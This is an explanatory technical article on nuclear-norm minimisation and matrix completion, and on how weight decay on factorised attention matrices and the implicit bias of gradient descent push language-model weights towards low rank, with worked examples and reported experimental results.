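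Soft-thresholding also makes fast algorithms possible. To fill in a partly observed matrix, Cai and colleagues alternate between shrinking the singular values of a working matrix and adding back a multiple of the remaining errors on the observed entries. This took 17 minutes on a desktop computer for a 30,000 by 30,000 matrix.

The drawback is that the penalty reduces the large singular values as much as the small ones. In the example, τ = 1 removes the ninety-nine small values but also reduces the 10 to 9, while the best rank-one approximation keeps the 10. *Low-rank Optimization with Convex Constraints* (2016) notes that usually no choice of penalty strength reproduces plain truncation. According to *Provable Low Rank Plus Sparse Matrix Separation Via Nonconvex Regularizers* (2021), the resulting bias grows in proportion to the spectral norm of the noise.

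Non-convex penalties that put less weight on large singular values reduce this bias. *An unbiased approach to low rank recovery* (2019) compares one such penalty with the nuclear norm on noisy data and finds that the non-convex penalty fits better at every rank, with a gap that grows with the noise. *A Scalable, Adaptive and Sound Nonconvex Regularizer for Low-rank Matrix Completion* (2020) reports that such penalties beat the nuclear norm in many applications, though they are much harder to optimise.

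### Two completions by hand

Matrix completion is the problem of filling in a matrix's missing entries. If a 2 by 2 matrix has rank 1 and one missing entry, setting the determinant to zero gives that entry exactly, as long as the diagonally opposite entry is not zero.

Take the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, x). It has rank one only at x = 1. Its squared nuclear norm is 3 + x² + 2|x − 1|, which simplifies to

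- (x − 1)² + 4 for x below 1
- (x + 1)² for x of 1 or more

The first expression decreases as x rises towards 1 and the second increases as x rises further, so the nuclear norm has its minimum, 2, at x = 1, where the matrix has rank one.

Now take the matrix with rows (x, 2) and (2, 1). It has rank one only at x = 4. Its squared nuclear norm is 9 + x² + 2|x − 4|, which simplifies to

- (x − 1)² + 16 for x below 4
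- (x + 1)² for x of 4 or more

The minimum is again at x = 1, where the singular values are 3 and 1 and the nuclear norm is 4. The rank-one answer, x = 4, has a nuclear norm of 5.

| x | Nuclear norm with rows (1, 1) and (1, x) | Nuclear norm with rows (x, 2) and (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.24 | 4.12 |
| 1 | **2** (rank one) | **4** (rank two) |
| 2 | 3 | 4.12 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 (rank one) |

We can confirm both minima without calculus by using the second definition of the nuclear norm. Let Y be the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), which has spectral norm 1. Then ⟨X, Y⟩ is the sum of the two off-diagonal entries, which is 2 in the first problem and 4 in the second, whatever x is. So no completion can have a smaller nuclear norm, and x = 1 attains this bound in both cases.

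Suppose the three known entries of a 2×2 matrix are positive, with d diagonally opposite the missing entry and b and c next to it. The rank-one answer is bc/d, and minimising the nuclear norm gives either bc/d or d, whichever is smaller. The method therefore fails whenever the correct entry is larger than the one opposite it. In *Stable rank one matrix completion*, Cosse and Demanet (2018) give the example of rows (1, ?) and (δ, 1) for a small δ. If δ is 0.01, the rank-one answer is 100, but minimising the nuclear norm gives 0.01. The alternative completion they print, 2/δ, has a larger nuclear norm than the rank-one matrix, but filling in δ instead gives a smaller one, which proves their point. Their own method, a larger convex problem built from products of the unknowns, recovers the right matrix whenever exactly one rank-one completion without zeros exists.

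### When the substitute is exact

These failures involve tiny matrices. Several theorems show that for large matrices and random data, minimising the nuclear norm usually recovers the lowest-rank matrix exactly.

Recht and colleagues proved the first such result, for general weighted sums. Their condition is that the map A roughly preserves the size of every low-rank matrix. The restricted isometry constant δr is the smallest number for which

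(1 − δr) ‖X‖ ≤ ‖A(X)‖ ≤ (1 + δr) ‖X‖

holds for all X of rank at most r, with the Frobenius norm for X and the ordinary length for A(X). Let X₀ be a matrix of rank r that produced the data. If δ₂ᵣ is below 1, no other matrix of rank r or less fits, because the difference between two such matrices has rank at most 2r, and A cannot send a non-zero matrix of that rank to zero. If δ₅ᵣ is below 1/10, the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm is X₀ itself.

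The argument for the second result uses the error R, the difference between the nuclear-norm solution and X₀. One part of R has rank at most 2r and overlaps with the row or column space of X₀. The rest is orthogonal to both spaces, so it adds its full nuclear norm to that of X₀. Since the solution's nuclear norm cannot exceed that of X₀, the nuclear norm of the orthogonal part is at most that of the low-rank part. Most of the error is therefore in a few directions, where A preserves size, so A(R) can be zero only if R is zero. Both matrices fit the data, so A(R) is zero and the solution equals X₀.

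If the weights in the sums are random, the condition holds with high probability once the number of sums reaches a constant times r(m + n) log(mn). Checking the condition for a given map is at least as hard as minimising the rank directly.

Observing single entries never satisfies this condition unless every entry is observed. A matrix with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere has rank one, and a sample that misses the 1 contains only zeros. Candès and Recht (2008), in *Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization*, exclude such matrices by requiring low coherence. The coherence of an r-dimensional column space is

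(n/r) × the largest squared length of a coordinate vector's projection onto that space

The coherence of the column space ranges from 1, when the space is spread evenly over all the coordinates, to n/r, when it contains a coordinate axis. Both the column space and the row space must have low coherence, and the entries of UVᵀ, where the columns of U and V are the singular vectors for the r non-zero singular values, must not be too large. The observed positions must also be uniformly random.

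Later work lowered the number of entries needed. Candès and Tao (2009), in *The Power of Convex Relaxation*, came within logarithmic factors of the minimum that any method needs, but required a stricter incoherence condition. Recht (2009), in *A Simpler Approach to Matrix Completion*, dropped that condition, shortened the proof and gave explicit constants. The table gives the sufficient number of entries for an n by n matrix of rank r.

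| Work | Data | Conditions on the matrix | Number that is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recht and colleagues | Random weighted sums | Rank r | Order of r n log n |
| Candès and Recht | Random entries | Low coherence, small rank | Order of n^1.2 r log n |
| Candès and Tao | Random entries | Strong incoherence | Order of n r (log n)⁶ |
| Recht | Random entries | Low coherence | 64 r n (log 2n)², times factors of at least 1 |

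None of these theorems restricts the sizes of the non-zero singular values, which can differ by any factor as long as the data contain no noise.

The constants are large. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix of rank one, Recht's formula requires more than 21 million entries, but the matrix has only 16.8 million. In practice, the method needs far fewer. Cai and colleagues recovered matrices of rank about 10, with nearly a billion entries, from about 0.4 percent of their entries, or roughly six times the number of degrees of freedom.

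Uniform sampling matters more than the constants. In film ratings, for example, some people rate far more films than others. *Collaborative Filtering in a Non-Uniform World* (2010) shows that, under uneven sampling, learning even a simple matrix can take on the order of n^(4/3) entries. Giving rows and columns different weights in the nuclear norm corrects for this and significantly improved predictions on the ratings that Netflix released.

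### Whether pretraining meets the conditions

The theorems assume data that are linear in the unknown matrix, a target that has low rank, and a solver that minimises the nuclear norm. Language-model pretraining meets the first condition only within a single layer. With the rest of the network held fixed, a layer's output Wx is linear in W, and an attention score is linear in the head's combined key-query matrix. But the training data specify only the next token, not these outputs or scores, and the model's prediction of that token depends on the weights through many nonlinear layers that all change at once. Balzano and colleagues write that the theory of how low-rank structure emerges in training is almost entirely limited to deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear functions between their layers.

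Even within one layer, the inputs look quite unlike the random measurements in the theorems. If they were about equally strong in every direction, plain truncation and truncation weighted by the inputs would give nearly the same matrix. But weighted truncation damaged LLaMA-7B far less. Some directions evidently affect the output much more than expected from their singular values, so a restricted isometry condition is unlikely to hold.

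The amount of data also differs. Minimizing the nuclear norm selects one matrix when many fit the data equally well, as happens when there are fewer equations than unknowns. OLMo 2's developers trained even its largest model on more than a hundred tokens per parameter. Some freedom in the weights surely remains, since removing a tenth of the parameters of several models did almost no harm, but it is not the kind of freedom the theorems describe.

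The need for a low-rank target is harder to assess. The theorems show that minimising the nuclear norm finds a low-rank solution if one exists, but not that one exists, so they cannot explain low-rank weights without assuming part of the answer. The results of Janson and colleagues suggest that transformers can work well with matrices at a quarter of full rank. But a 4096 by 4096 matrix of rank 1024 has 7.3 million degrees of freedom, which is 44 percent of its number of entries, and with the logarithmic factors the theorems would require more measurements than there are entries. The theorems are therefore useful mainly for ranks far below those that truncation experiments suggest language models need.

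The standard pretraining loss contains no nuclear norm, so the optimiser would have to minimise it indirectly, through weight decay or its own implicit bias, and each of these effects has to be shown separately. The measured weights show little sign of a strong effect of this kind. An effective nuclear-norm penalty usually leaves many singular values at exactly zero, as soft-thresholding does. By Altaf's threshold count, at most 2.4 percent of the singular values in Qwen2.5-0.5B could be zero on average. Training noise could turn exact zeros into small positive values, but to explain this count it would have to lift nearly all of them above the cut-off.

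## How weight decay on two factors becomes a nuclear-norm penalty

Pretraining recipes rarely include an explicit nuclear-norm penalty, but most include weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Kobayashi and colleagues note that GPT-3, LLaMA, Llama 2 and the Vision Transformer (an image model) all used a decay strength of 0.1. For plain gradient descent, decay of strength λ has the same effect as adding λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. For a single matrix, this is a squared Frobenius penalty, which does not tend to produce zero singular values. In an attention head, though, the loss depends on the query and key matrices only through their product, so the penalty has a different effect.

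### The identity

Srebro, Rennie and Jaakkola, in *Maximum-Margin Matrix Factorization* (2004), studied tables of film ratings. They modelled a table as W = ABᵀ, with one row of A for each user and one row of B for each film. Earlier methods gave A and B few columns, which limits the rank of W. Srebro and colleagues allowed any number of columns and penalised the squared entries instead. Their method rests on the identity

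‖W‖* = the smallest value of ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) over all A and B with ABᵀ = W

where the norms of A and B are Frobenius norms.

The identity is easiest to see with single numbers. The number 6 can be factored as 1 × 6, 2 × 3 or √6 × √6, and half the sum of the squared factors is 18.5, 6.5 or 6, respectively. The even split gives the smallest penalty, which equals the size of the product, 6, rather than its square, 36.

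*Nuclear Norm Regularization for Deep Learning* (2024) gives a short proof for matrices. In outline, it starts by writing W = USVᵀ with only the non-zero singular values, so that U and V have perpendicular columns of length one.

1. The nuclear norm is the sum of the diagonal entries of S, and S = UᵀWV = (UᵀA)(VᵀB)ᵀ. That sum equals the sum of the products of corresponding entries of UᵀA and VᵀB.
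2. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this is at most ‖UᵀA‖ ‖VᵀB‖. Multiplying by Uᵀ or Vᵀ cannot increase the Frobenius norm, so the nuclear norm is at most ‖A‖ ‖B‖.
3. The product of two numbers is at most half the sum of their squares, so ‖A‖ ‖B‖ is at most ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²).
4. The choice A = U√S and B = V√S reaches the bound. Its product is W, and each factor has squared norm s1 + s2 + ..., the nuclear norm of W.

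So for any loss L, minimising L(ABᵀ) + (λ/2)(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) over the factors gives the same minimum value as minimising L(W) + λ‖W‖* over W, if the factors have enough columns.

### Balanced factors

The two penalties are equal exactly when AᵀA = BᵀB, a condition often called balance. Balance means that corresponding columns of A and B have the same length, and that the angle between any two columns of A equals the angle between the corresponding columns of B.

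To show that balance is enough, let M = AᵀA = BᵀB. Then A = P√M and B = Q√M for some P and Q that preserve lengths, so ABᵀ = PMQᵀ. The singular values of ABᵀ are therefore the eigenvalues of M, which add up to ‖A‖² = ‖B‖². Balance is also necessary, because equality in steps 2 and 3 of the proof requires that UᵀA = VᵀB and that the columns of A and B lie in the column spaces of U and V, respectively.

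The penalty can exceed the nuclear norm of the product even when the two factors have equal norms. If A is diagonal with entries 2 and 1, and B is diagonal with entries 1 and 2, both have squared norm 5 and the penalty is 5. Their product is twice the identity, whose nuclear norm is 4. Setting both factors to √2 times the identity gives the same product with a penalty of 4.

An attention head's scores stay the same when A becomes AM and B becomes B(M⁻¹)ᵀ for any invertible M, so the head can move towards balance without changing the loss. The penalty on the factors does vary among these versions of the head, and it is lowest at a balanced one.

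### Attention heads under weight decay

Kobayashi and colleagues apply the identity to the combined key-query matrix and the combined value-output matrix of each head. They prove three results about the loss with a squared penalty on the factors.

The simplest is that every stationary point, where the gradient is zero, is balanced. Let G be minus the gradient of L with respect to W = ABᵀ. At a stationary point, the loss and the penalty cancel in each factor:

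λA = GB and λB = GᵀA

Multiplying the left equation by Aᵀ gives λAᵀA = AᵀGB. The right equation gives AᵀG = λBᵀ, so λAᵀA = λBᵀB. The factors are therefore balanced for any differentiable L and any positive λ.

They also show that the local minima match. A pair (A, B) is a local minimum of the factor loss exactly when it is balanced and its product is a local minimum of the nuclear-norm loss among matrices that the head is wide enough to produce. If a small change to the factors lowered the factor loss, the new product would lower the nuclear-norm loss, because the nuclear-norm loss never exceeds the factor loss. Conversely, if a small change to the product lowered the nuclear-norm loss, the new product could be split into balanced factors close to the old ones, which would lower the factor loss. Splitting a matrix into two factors therefore adds no bad local minima, although training can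 still reach a different solution. Wang and Jacot had already proved a more general version without the limit on width.

The third result concerns training before it reaches a minimum. Under gradient flow, the factors change at the rates dA/dt = GB − λA and dB/dt = GᵀA − λB. In the rate of change of AᵀA − BᵀB, all the terms with G cancel, which leaves

d/dt (AᵀA − BᵀB) = −2λ (AᵀA − BᵀB)

The imbalance decays exponentially for any loss. Kobayashi and colleagues also bound the gap between the two penalties by a multiple of the square root of the imbalance, so the gap decays exponentially too, as long as the weights stay bounded. The weights stay bounded if the loss is bounded below, as the usual language-model loss is.

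How long this takes depends on λ and on the sum of the learning rates over training. In the language-model experiments below, the decay is 0.1 and the learning rates sum to about 56. If the optimiser behaved like gradient flow, training would shrink the initial imbalance by a factor of about 80,000.

### A worked example

Kobayashi and colleagues show the effect on rank with a two-layer linear network whose inputs are uncorrelated and have variance one. Training it amounts to minimising

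½ ‖D − ABᵀ‖² + (λ/2)(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²)

The example uses 5 by 5 factors and a diagonal target D with singular values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. By the identity, the best product is the singular value shrinkage of D, which lowers each singular value by λ but not below zero. Fitting a single matrix W with the penalty (λ/2)‖W‖² gives D/(1 + λ) instead. The table uses λ = 0.4.

| Target singular value | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
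|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single matrix | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Product of two factors | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The single matrix keeps rank five no matter how large λ is, while the product has rank three, although its factors are wide enough for rank five. When Kobayashi and colleagues trained the factors by gradient descent, the singular values converged to the predicted values.

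The reason can be seen in a single direction. When a single number w is fitted to a positive target s, moving w up from zero reduces the squared error by about sw and raises the penalty by λw²/2. For small enough w, the reduction in error is larger, so the minimum is never at w = 0. When a product ab is fitted instead, the error falls by about sab and the penalty rises by λ(a² + b²)/2. Both changes are second-order, and with a = b they are sa² and λa², so the product stays at zero if s is below λ.

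The same rule holds for a general loss. Combining the two stationary equations gives GGᵀA = λ²A, so a head keeps only directions in which the gradient of the loss with respect to the product has singular value exactly λ. Directions with a smaller singular value disappear. The effect of a given λ therefore depends on the scale of the loss. If the squared error in the example had no factor of one half, the threshold would be 0.2 and only the smallest singular value would vanish.

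### Experiments with transformers

To test this in transformers, Kobayashi and colleagues trained 125-million-parameter language models on the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, following the GPT-3 recipe with the AdamW optimiser. They varied the decay on the attention matrices separately from the decay on the feed-forward matrices. For each head's two combined matrices, they measured the pseudo-rank, which is the share of singular values needed to make up 95 percent of their total. In the layers they plotted, stronger decay on attention clearly lowered the pseudo-rank, and even a decay of 0.1 lowered it noticeably compared with no decay. A Vision Transformer trained for 24 hours on ImageNet photographs showed the same pattern.

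The pseudo-rank falls as the theory predicts, but how far it falls at ordinary decay strengths is less certain, since *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* finds nearly full-rank products at a decay of 0.1.

Kobayashi and colleagues also measured perplexity on held-out text after training on 10 billion tokens. The table's rows show decay strengths for the feed-forward matrices, and its columns show decay strengths for the attention matrices.

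| Feed-forward decay | Attention 0 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 12.01 | 11.98 | 11.92 | 12.02 |
| 0.01 | 11.94 | 11.95 | 11.94 | 11.89 | 11.97 |
| 0.025 | 11.89 | 11.90 | 11.90 | 11.80 | 11.92 |
| 0.1 | 11.72 | 11.71 | 11.68 | 11.67 | 11.70 |
| 0.25 | 11.63 | 11.65 | 11.62 | 11.52 | 11.58 |

An attention decay of 0.1 works best in every row, which the researchers take as a sign that some pressure towards low rank helps. But raising attention decay from 0 to 0.1 lowers perplexity by only 0.05 to 0.11, with standard errors of up to 0.05. Raising feed-forward decay from 0 to 0.25 lowers it by 0.36 to 0.44, even though the identity does not apply to those matrices. Weight decay evidently helps for other reasons too, so the small gain from attention decay need not come from lower rank.

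In a smaller, more direct test of the mechanism, Kobayashi and colleagues trained a two-layer, attention-only transformer to recall which of 20 tokens was paired with a given token, with 5 percent of the labels replaced at random. The imbalance between the factors shrank towards zero, faster with stronger decay, and the gap between the two penalties closed as the imbalance shrank.

### Balance in Llama 2

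Training large models at several decay strengths would have been expensive, so Kobayashi and colleagues looked for signs of the effect in the released Llama-2-7B. They compared the squared length of each column of a head's query matrix with that of the matching column of its key matrix, did the same for the value and output matrices, and found that the lengths mostly agreed. Across all heads and layers, the nuclear norm of the product was almost equal to half the sum of the two matrices' squared Frobenius norms. A pretrained Vision Transformer gave similar results.

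This is weaker evidence than it looks, because an untrained head would pass the test too. Each head in Llama-2-7B has query and key matrices of 4096 by 128. The columns of a random matrix of that shape are nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length, so two independent random matrices with the same variance are already close to balanced. By the random-matrix calculation, the nuclear norm of their product is about 99 percent of the bound. Gradient flow without weight decay would preserve this balance, since AᵀA − BᵀB does not change when λ = 0. AdamW does not preserve it exactly, so the result shows that balance survived or returned in a real training run, but not that weight decay was responsible.

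Balance also does not imply low rank. If A and B are both the identity matrix, they are exactly balanced and their product has full rank. The random head is a similar case, since its 128 singular values are all of comparable size. When the factors are balanced, the squared penalty on a head's weights equals a nuclear-norm penalty on the product. The rank then depends on how strong the penalty is and on how many directions reduce the loss.

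### AdamW does not minimise a squared penalty

The theorems about stationary points and gradient flow assume a squared penalty in the loss. Language-model training normally uses AdamW, which instead shrinks each weight directly by a fixed proportion. AdamW also divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, but it does not apply this division to the shrinkage.

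Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, show that if AdamW converges, its limit is a stationary point of the original loss under the constraint that no weight is larger than 1/λ in absolute value. The result assumes training on the full dataset at every step, learning rates that never increase but have an infinite sum, and the usual ordering of AdamW's two averaging constants. With λ = 0.1, the limit on each weight is 10. Kobayashi and colleagues start their weights with a standard deviation of 0.02, so a typical weight would have to grow 500-fold to reach it. If no weight does, the constraint has no effect, and AdamW converges to a stationary point of the original loss with no nuclear-norm penalty.

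Xie and Li leave out ε, a small constant that practical versions of AdamW add to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Kobayashi and colleagues include it and find that, when the weights are much smaller than 1/λ, AdamW's stationary points match those of a loss with a squared penalty. They confirm this on a problem with two unknowns. The correspondence is mathematically sound, but the penalty's strength is ελ, which is close to zero in practice. In their language-model runs, ε is 10⁻⁸, so a decay of 0.1 corresponds to a penalty of 10⁻⁹. At that strength, a head would drop only directions in which the loss gradient is almost zero.

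Yet in the experiments, which used AdamW, pseudo-rank did fall with decay, probably because real training does not converge. Each step uses a small random batch, so the gradients of individual weights stay noisy even when their averages are small, and AdamW's denominator stays at the size of the noise. If a weight w has settled around a steady value and its typical gradient size is g, the average pull of the loss, divided by g, must balance the shrinkage λw, so the average pull is λgw. A squared penalty of strength λg would produce the same pull, and λg is far larger than ελ whenever the noise is well above ε.

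If g were about the same for all the weights in a matrix, this would again give a nuclear-norm penalty on the product. In practice g varies from weight to weight, so the penalty is not a function of the singular values. The theory is therefore a reasonable guide to the direction of the effect under AdamW, but the strength depends on the gradient noise as well as on λ. Kobayashi and colleagues extend their analysis to gradient flow with momentum, noise and separate decay. There the imbalance shrinks exponentially to a floor set by the noise, but that model does not divide by gradient size.

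### Matrices that the identity does not cover

The nuclear norm appears because a head computes the same function when one factor is multiplied by any invertible matrix M and the other by its inverse. In other parts of a transformer, and in some newer attention designs, this holds for fewer choices of M.

In a feed-forward layer, a nonlinear function stands between the up-projection and the down-projection, so the output does not depend on their product alone. If the function sets negative entries to zero, as in the original transformer, doubling a hidden unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged. The penalty is smallest when the two sets of weights have equal norm, and it then equals λ times the sum, over hidden units, of the incoming norm times the outgoing norm. This favours using fewer hidden units, which does not necessarily lower the rank.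 The base transformer has 2048 hidden units for vectors of 512 entries, so it could lose three quarters of them and still have matrices of rank 512. To get a nuclear-norm penalty on a feed-forward matrix, one has to add it explicitly, as *Spectral Weight Decay* does.

Llama models complicate the attention case as well, because they encode a token's position by rotating pairs of entries in its query and key through an angle that depends on the position. A score then depends on A and Bᵀ with a rotation between them that changes with the distance between the tokens. The only exchanges between the factors that leave all scores unchanged are those that commute with the rotations, essentially a rescaling and a rotation of each pair of columns. The penalty still favours using fewer pairs, but it is generally larger than the nuclear norm of ABᵀ. For Llama-2-7B, the theory therefore predicts only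 that each pair of columns in A has the same total squared length as the matching pair in B, and makes no prediction about the angles between pairs.

When several heads share one key matrix, as in Llama 3, the identity applies to the heads as a group. Stacking their query matrices vertically gives a single tall factor, and weight decay penalises the nuclear norm of the stacked products. One head's product could have low rank even if the stack does not.

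Some models also use query-key normalisation, which rescales every query and key to a standard length before comparing them. *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* (2026) points out that the overall size of the query and key matrices then has no effect on the output. Ordinary weight decay changes only that size, so it does not itself change the relative sizes of the singular values.

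### A solvable model of one head

The theorems of Kobayashi and colleagues hold for any loss, so they cannot predict how much rank a head will keep. Boncoraglio and colleagues calculate this for a simplified head that uses the same d by p matrix W for queries and keys, so its scores depend on WWᵀ. The inputs are short sequences of random Gaussian vectors, and the correct outputs come from another head with a fixed matrix S₀, plus noise. The results hold in the limit of large vector length d, with the number of training examples n growing in proportion to d² and the head width p in proportion to d. They support their formulas with a proof sketch and simulations rather than a complete proof.

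In this model, balance is automatic because both factors are the same matrix, and the nuclear norm of WWᵀ is exactly ‖W‖². The learned product has the same distribution of eigenvalues as

η × max(S₀ + δZ − εI, 0)

where Z is a symmetric random matrix and the maximum acts on the eigenvalues. The training data give the head a noisy view of S₀, with noise level δ. Weight decay subtracts a fixed amount ε (unrelated to AdamW's constant) from every eigenvalue and removes those that would become negative. The factor η rescales the rest. This is again singular value shrinkage, with a threshold that depends on the data as well as on λ.

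Simulations with Adam at d = 200 closely matched the predicted eigenvalues. With few examples, most eigenvalues were zero. As n grew, more became nonzero, then some separated from the noise, and at n = 40d² the learned eigenvalues formed two groups. When the eigenvalues of S₀ follow a power law, the head recovers the strongest directions first and weaker ones as the data increase. The learned rank therefore grows with the amount of data, unless the target itself has low rank.

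The factorised form helps when the target has low rank. Boncoraglio and colleagues compared it with training the product directly as one symmetric matrix under a squared Frobenius penalty, tuning the penalty strength for each. With a target of rank 0.05d, the factorised head had lower test error at every sample size. For a target of very low rank r, the factorised head needs on the order of dr examples, while the single matrix needs on the order of d². Widening the head beyond the number of surviving eigenvalues did not change the error.

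Using one matrix for both queries and keys probably exaggerates the low rank. WWᵀ cannot have negative eigenvalues, so the formula removes them even when ε is zero. When noise dominates, about half the eigenvalues vanish for this reason alone. An ordinary head uses separate matrices, whose product can be any matrix that the head's width permits. The researchers do not expect separate matrices to behave very differently, but they have not analysed them. They list the shared matrix as a limitation, along with the single head and the inputs that vary equally in all directions.

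### Where the width of a head matters

The identity implies that a head's width matters only if the head is too narrow to hold the best solution. *Phase Transitions in Attention* finds a stronger dependence on width using a different calculation. It treats the weights as random draws from a Gaussian prior, the Bayesian counterpart of weight decay, and calculates how probable each product of the query and key matrices is. Every pair of factors with the same product contributes to that probability, whereas the identity counts only the pair with the smallest weight-decay penalty.

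For vectors of length d and a head of width k, the cost of a product (minus the logarithm of its probability, up to a constant) is a sum over its singular values σ:

(k/2) [ √(1 + x²) − 1 + ln( 2 / (1 + √(1 + x²)) ) ], with x = σ/σ₀

The crossover scale σ₀ is k√(g₁g₂)/(2d), where g₁ and g₂ set the variances of the two matrices. The penalty is proportional to σ² when σ is well below σ₀, like the squared Frobenius norm, and to σ when σ is well above σ₀, like the nuclear norm.

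Typical singular values of the product are about 2√(d/k) times σ₀, whatever the variances are, so the Frobenius approximation holds only when heads are much wider than the token vectors. Ordinary heads are much narrower. Typical singular values are about 5.7σ₀ for the base transformer, with d = 512 and k = 64, and about 11σ₀ for Llama-2-7B, so both would be in the nuclear-norm range. Intuitively, each entry of the product is a sum of k random terms, so when k is large the entries behave like independent Gaussian numbers, and a Gaussian prior on a single matrix is equivalent to a squared Frobenius penalty.

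The formula is only approximate for narrow heads, because it gives a finite penalty to matrices of every rank, while a head of width 64 cannot produce a product of rank above 64. It also describes only the prior, and ordinary training does not sample from a Bayesian posterior.

The same paper finds that this difference can disappear in the attention patterns. If the token vectors and queries have many more dimensions than the text has tokens, a head with separate query and key matrices has the same prior over attention patterns as a head with one combined matrix. The scores for a short text depend on the product of the query and key matrices in only a few directions, so two priors that treat the product's singular values differently can still give the scores the same distribution.

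## Whether gradient descent minimises the nuclear norm without a penalty

Weight decay on two matrices acts as a nuclear-norm penalty on their product, but Sheen and colleagues claim that gradient flow leads to a small nuclear norm even without a penalty. Researchers call a preference that comes from the training algorithm rather than the loss an implicit bias. They first studied implicit bias in problems such as matrix completion, where the nuclear norm does not describe it in general.

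### The 2017 conjecture

*Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues, 2017) considers an unknown n by n symmetric matrix X with no negative eigenvalues, whose nuclear norm is the sum of its diagonal entries. The data are m weighted sums of the entries of X, with m much smaller than n², and therefore many matrices fit the data exactly.

If gradient descent adjusts the entries of X directly and starts from zero, each step adds a combination of the m matrices that hold the weights of the sums, so X stays in their span and training ends at the fitting matrix with the smallest Frobenius norm. Gunasekar and colleagues instead wrote X = UUᵀ and ran gradient descent on U. When U is as large as X, this doesn't limit the rank, but it changes which solution training reaches. With a 50 by 50 matrix of rank 2 and 300 random sums, small steps from a small starting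 U reconstructed the matrix well, and the solution's nuclear norm was close to the minimum.

This led them to a conjecture about gradient flow started from αX₀, where X₀ is any full-rank matrix. The conjecture is that if the end point of the flow approaches a limit as α goes to zero, and that limit fits the data exactly, then it has the smallest nuclear norm of all the matrices that fit the data.

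The earlier problem x + 2y = 2 shows the mechanism. Here x and y are the entries of a diagonal matrix, with x = u² and y = v², and gradient flow on u and v starts from x = y = α. Each entry grows in proportion to its own size, and y grows at twice the proportional rate of x because its coefficient is 2. When x has grown by some factor, y has grown by the square of that factor, so y = x²/α throughout. Combining this with x + 2y = 2 gives the end point for each α.

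| Training | x | y | x + y |
|---|---|---|---|
| On x and y directly, from zero | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| On u and v, from α = 1 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 1.39 |
| On u and v, from α = 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| On u and v, from α = 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.995 | 1.005 |

As α shrinks, the solution approaches (0, 1), which has the smallest sum. A start of ordinary size does not produce this preference.

Gunasekar and colleagues proved the conjecture for starts at a multiple of the identity when the m measurement matrices commute. Such matrices share one set of eigenvectors, and training changes only the eigenvalues along them. As α goes to zero, every eigenvalue that stays above zero must have received the same total growth, and no other eigenvalue can have received more. After rescaling, the total growth is a combination Y of the measurement matrices, with eigenvalue 1 on the directions that survive and at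 most 1 elsewhere. Because Y is a combination of the measurement matrices, ⟨X, Y⟩ is the same for every matrix X that fits the data. This value equals the nuclear norm of the solution and is a lower bound on the nuclear norm of every other matrix that fits, so the solution has the minimum nuclear norm.

Matrix completion usually breaks the commutativity condition, because the measurement matrices for entries such as (1, 2) and (2, 3) do not commute. The evidence for such cases was numerical. In a grid of up to 150,000 small completion problems, gradient descent mostly reached near-minimal nuclear norms, with deviations small enough to be numerical error. On 100,000 film ratings, however, gradient descent on two factors reached a nuclear norm of 8,876, compared with a minimum of 8,391 and 20,912 for direct training of the full matrix. The researchers suggested that the gap between the factorised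 solution and the minimum might come from the non-zero start or numerical error, or might mean that the conjecture needed weakening. The factorised solution predicted held-out ratings slightly better than the minimum-norm one, with an error of 0.263 against 0.288.

### Adding depth

In *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019) replaced the two factors with a product of N full-sized matrices. They proved that, for commuting measurements, the limit has the smallest nuclear norm however many factors there are. If the nuclear norm were the whole explanation, extra factors would make no difference.

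The experiments tested recovery of a 100 by 100 matrix of rank 5 from some of its entries. With few observed entries, products of three or four matrices recovered the missing ones much better than products of two. With many observed entries, training at every depth found the matrix with the minimum nuclear norm, which was also the true matrix. With fewer, the minimum-norm matrix was no longer the true one, and training reached solutions with a lower effective rank and a higher nuclear norm, a difference that grew with depth.

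To explain this, Arora and colleagues derived how each singular value s of the product changes under gradient flow from balanced factors:

ds/dt = N s^(2 − 2/N) g

Here g is the pull of the loss along that singular direction. For a single matrix, N = 1 and the power of s is zero, so a singular value's size has no effect on its speed. For two factors the speed is proportional to s, and for three it is proportional to s^(4/3). If the loss pulls equally on singular values of 1 and 0.01, the larger one moves 100 times as fast with two factors and about 460 times as fast with three. Arora and colleagues concluded that there may be no single norm that describes this process.

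### A problem where every norm grows without limit

Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, proved a stronger result using a matrix with rows (x, 1) and (1, 0), where x is missing. Its determinant is −1 for every x, so every completion has rank two. Its squared nuclear norm is x² + 4, which is smallest at x = 0, where both singular values are 1. As x grows, the larger singular value approaches x and the smaller approaches 1/x, so the matrix gets closer to rank one while its nuclear norm increases.

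Gradient flow on two or more factors can push x towards infinity. By the formula of Arora and colleagues, a singular value slows down as it nears zero and never reaches it, so the determinant of the product W cannot change sign. If it starts positive, then

x w₂₂ > w₁₂ w₂₁

at all times. As training fits the data, w₁₂ and w₂₁ approach 1 and w₂₂ approaches 0, so x must exceed roughly 1/w₂₂ in absolute value. Once the loss, half the sum of the squared errors, has fallen to 0.0001, x is at least 68. At zero loss every norm is infinite, while the effective rank approaches 1.

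The result covers only starts with a positive determinant, which are half of random starts. Razin and Cohen proved that the loss reaches zero for two factors whose product starts at a small multiple of the identity, and showed it in experiments for other starts.

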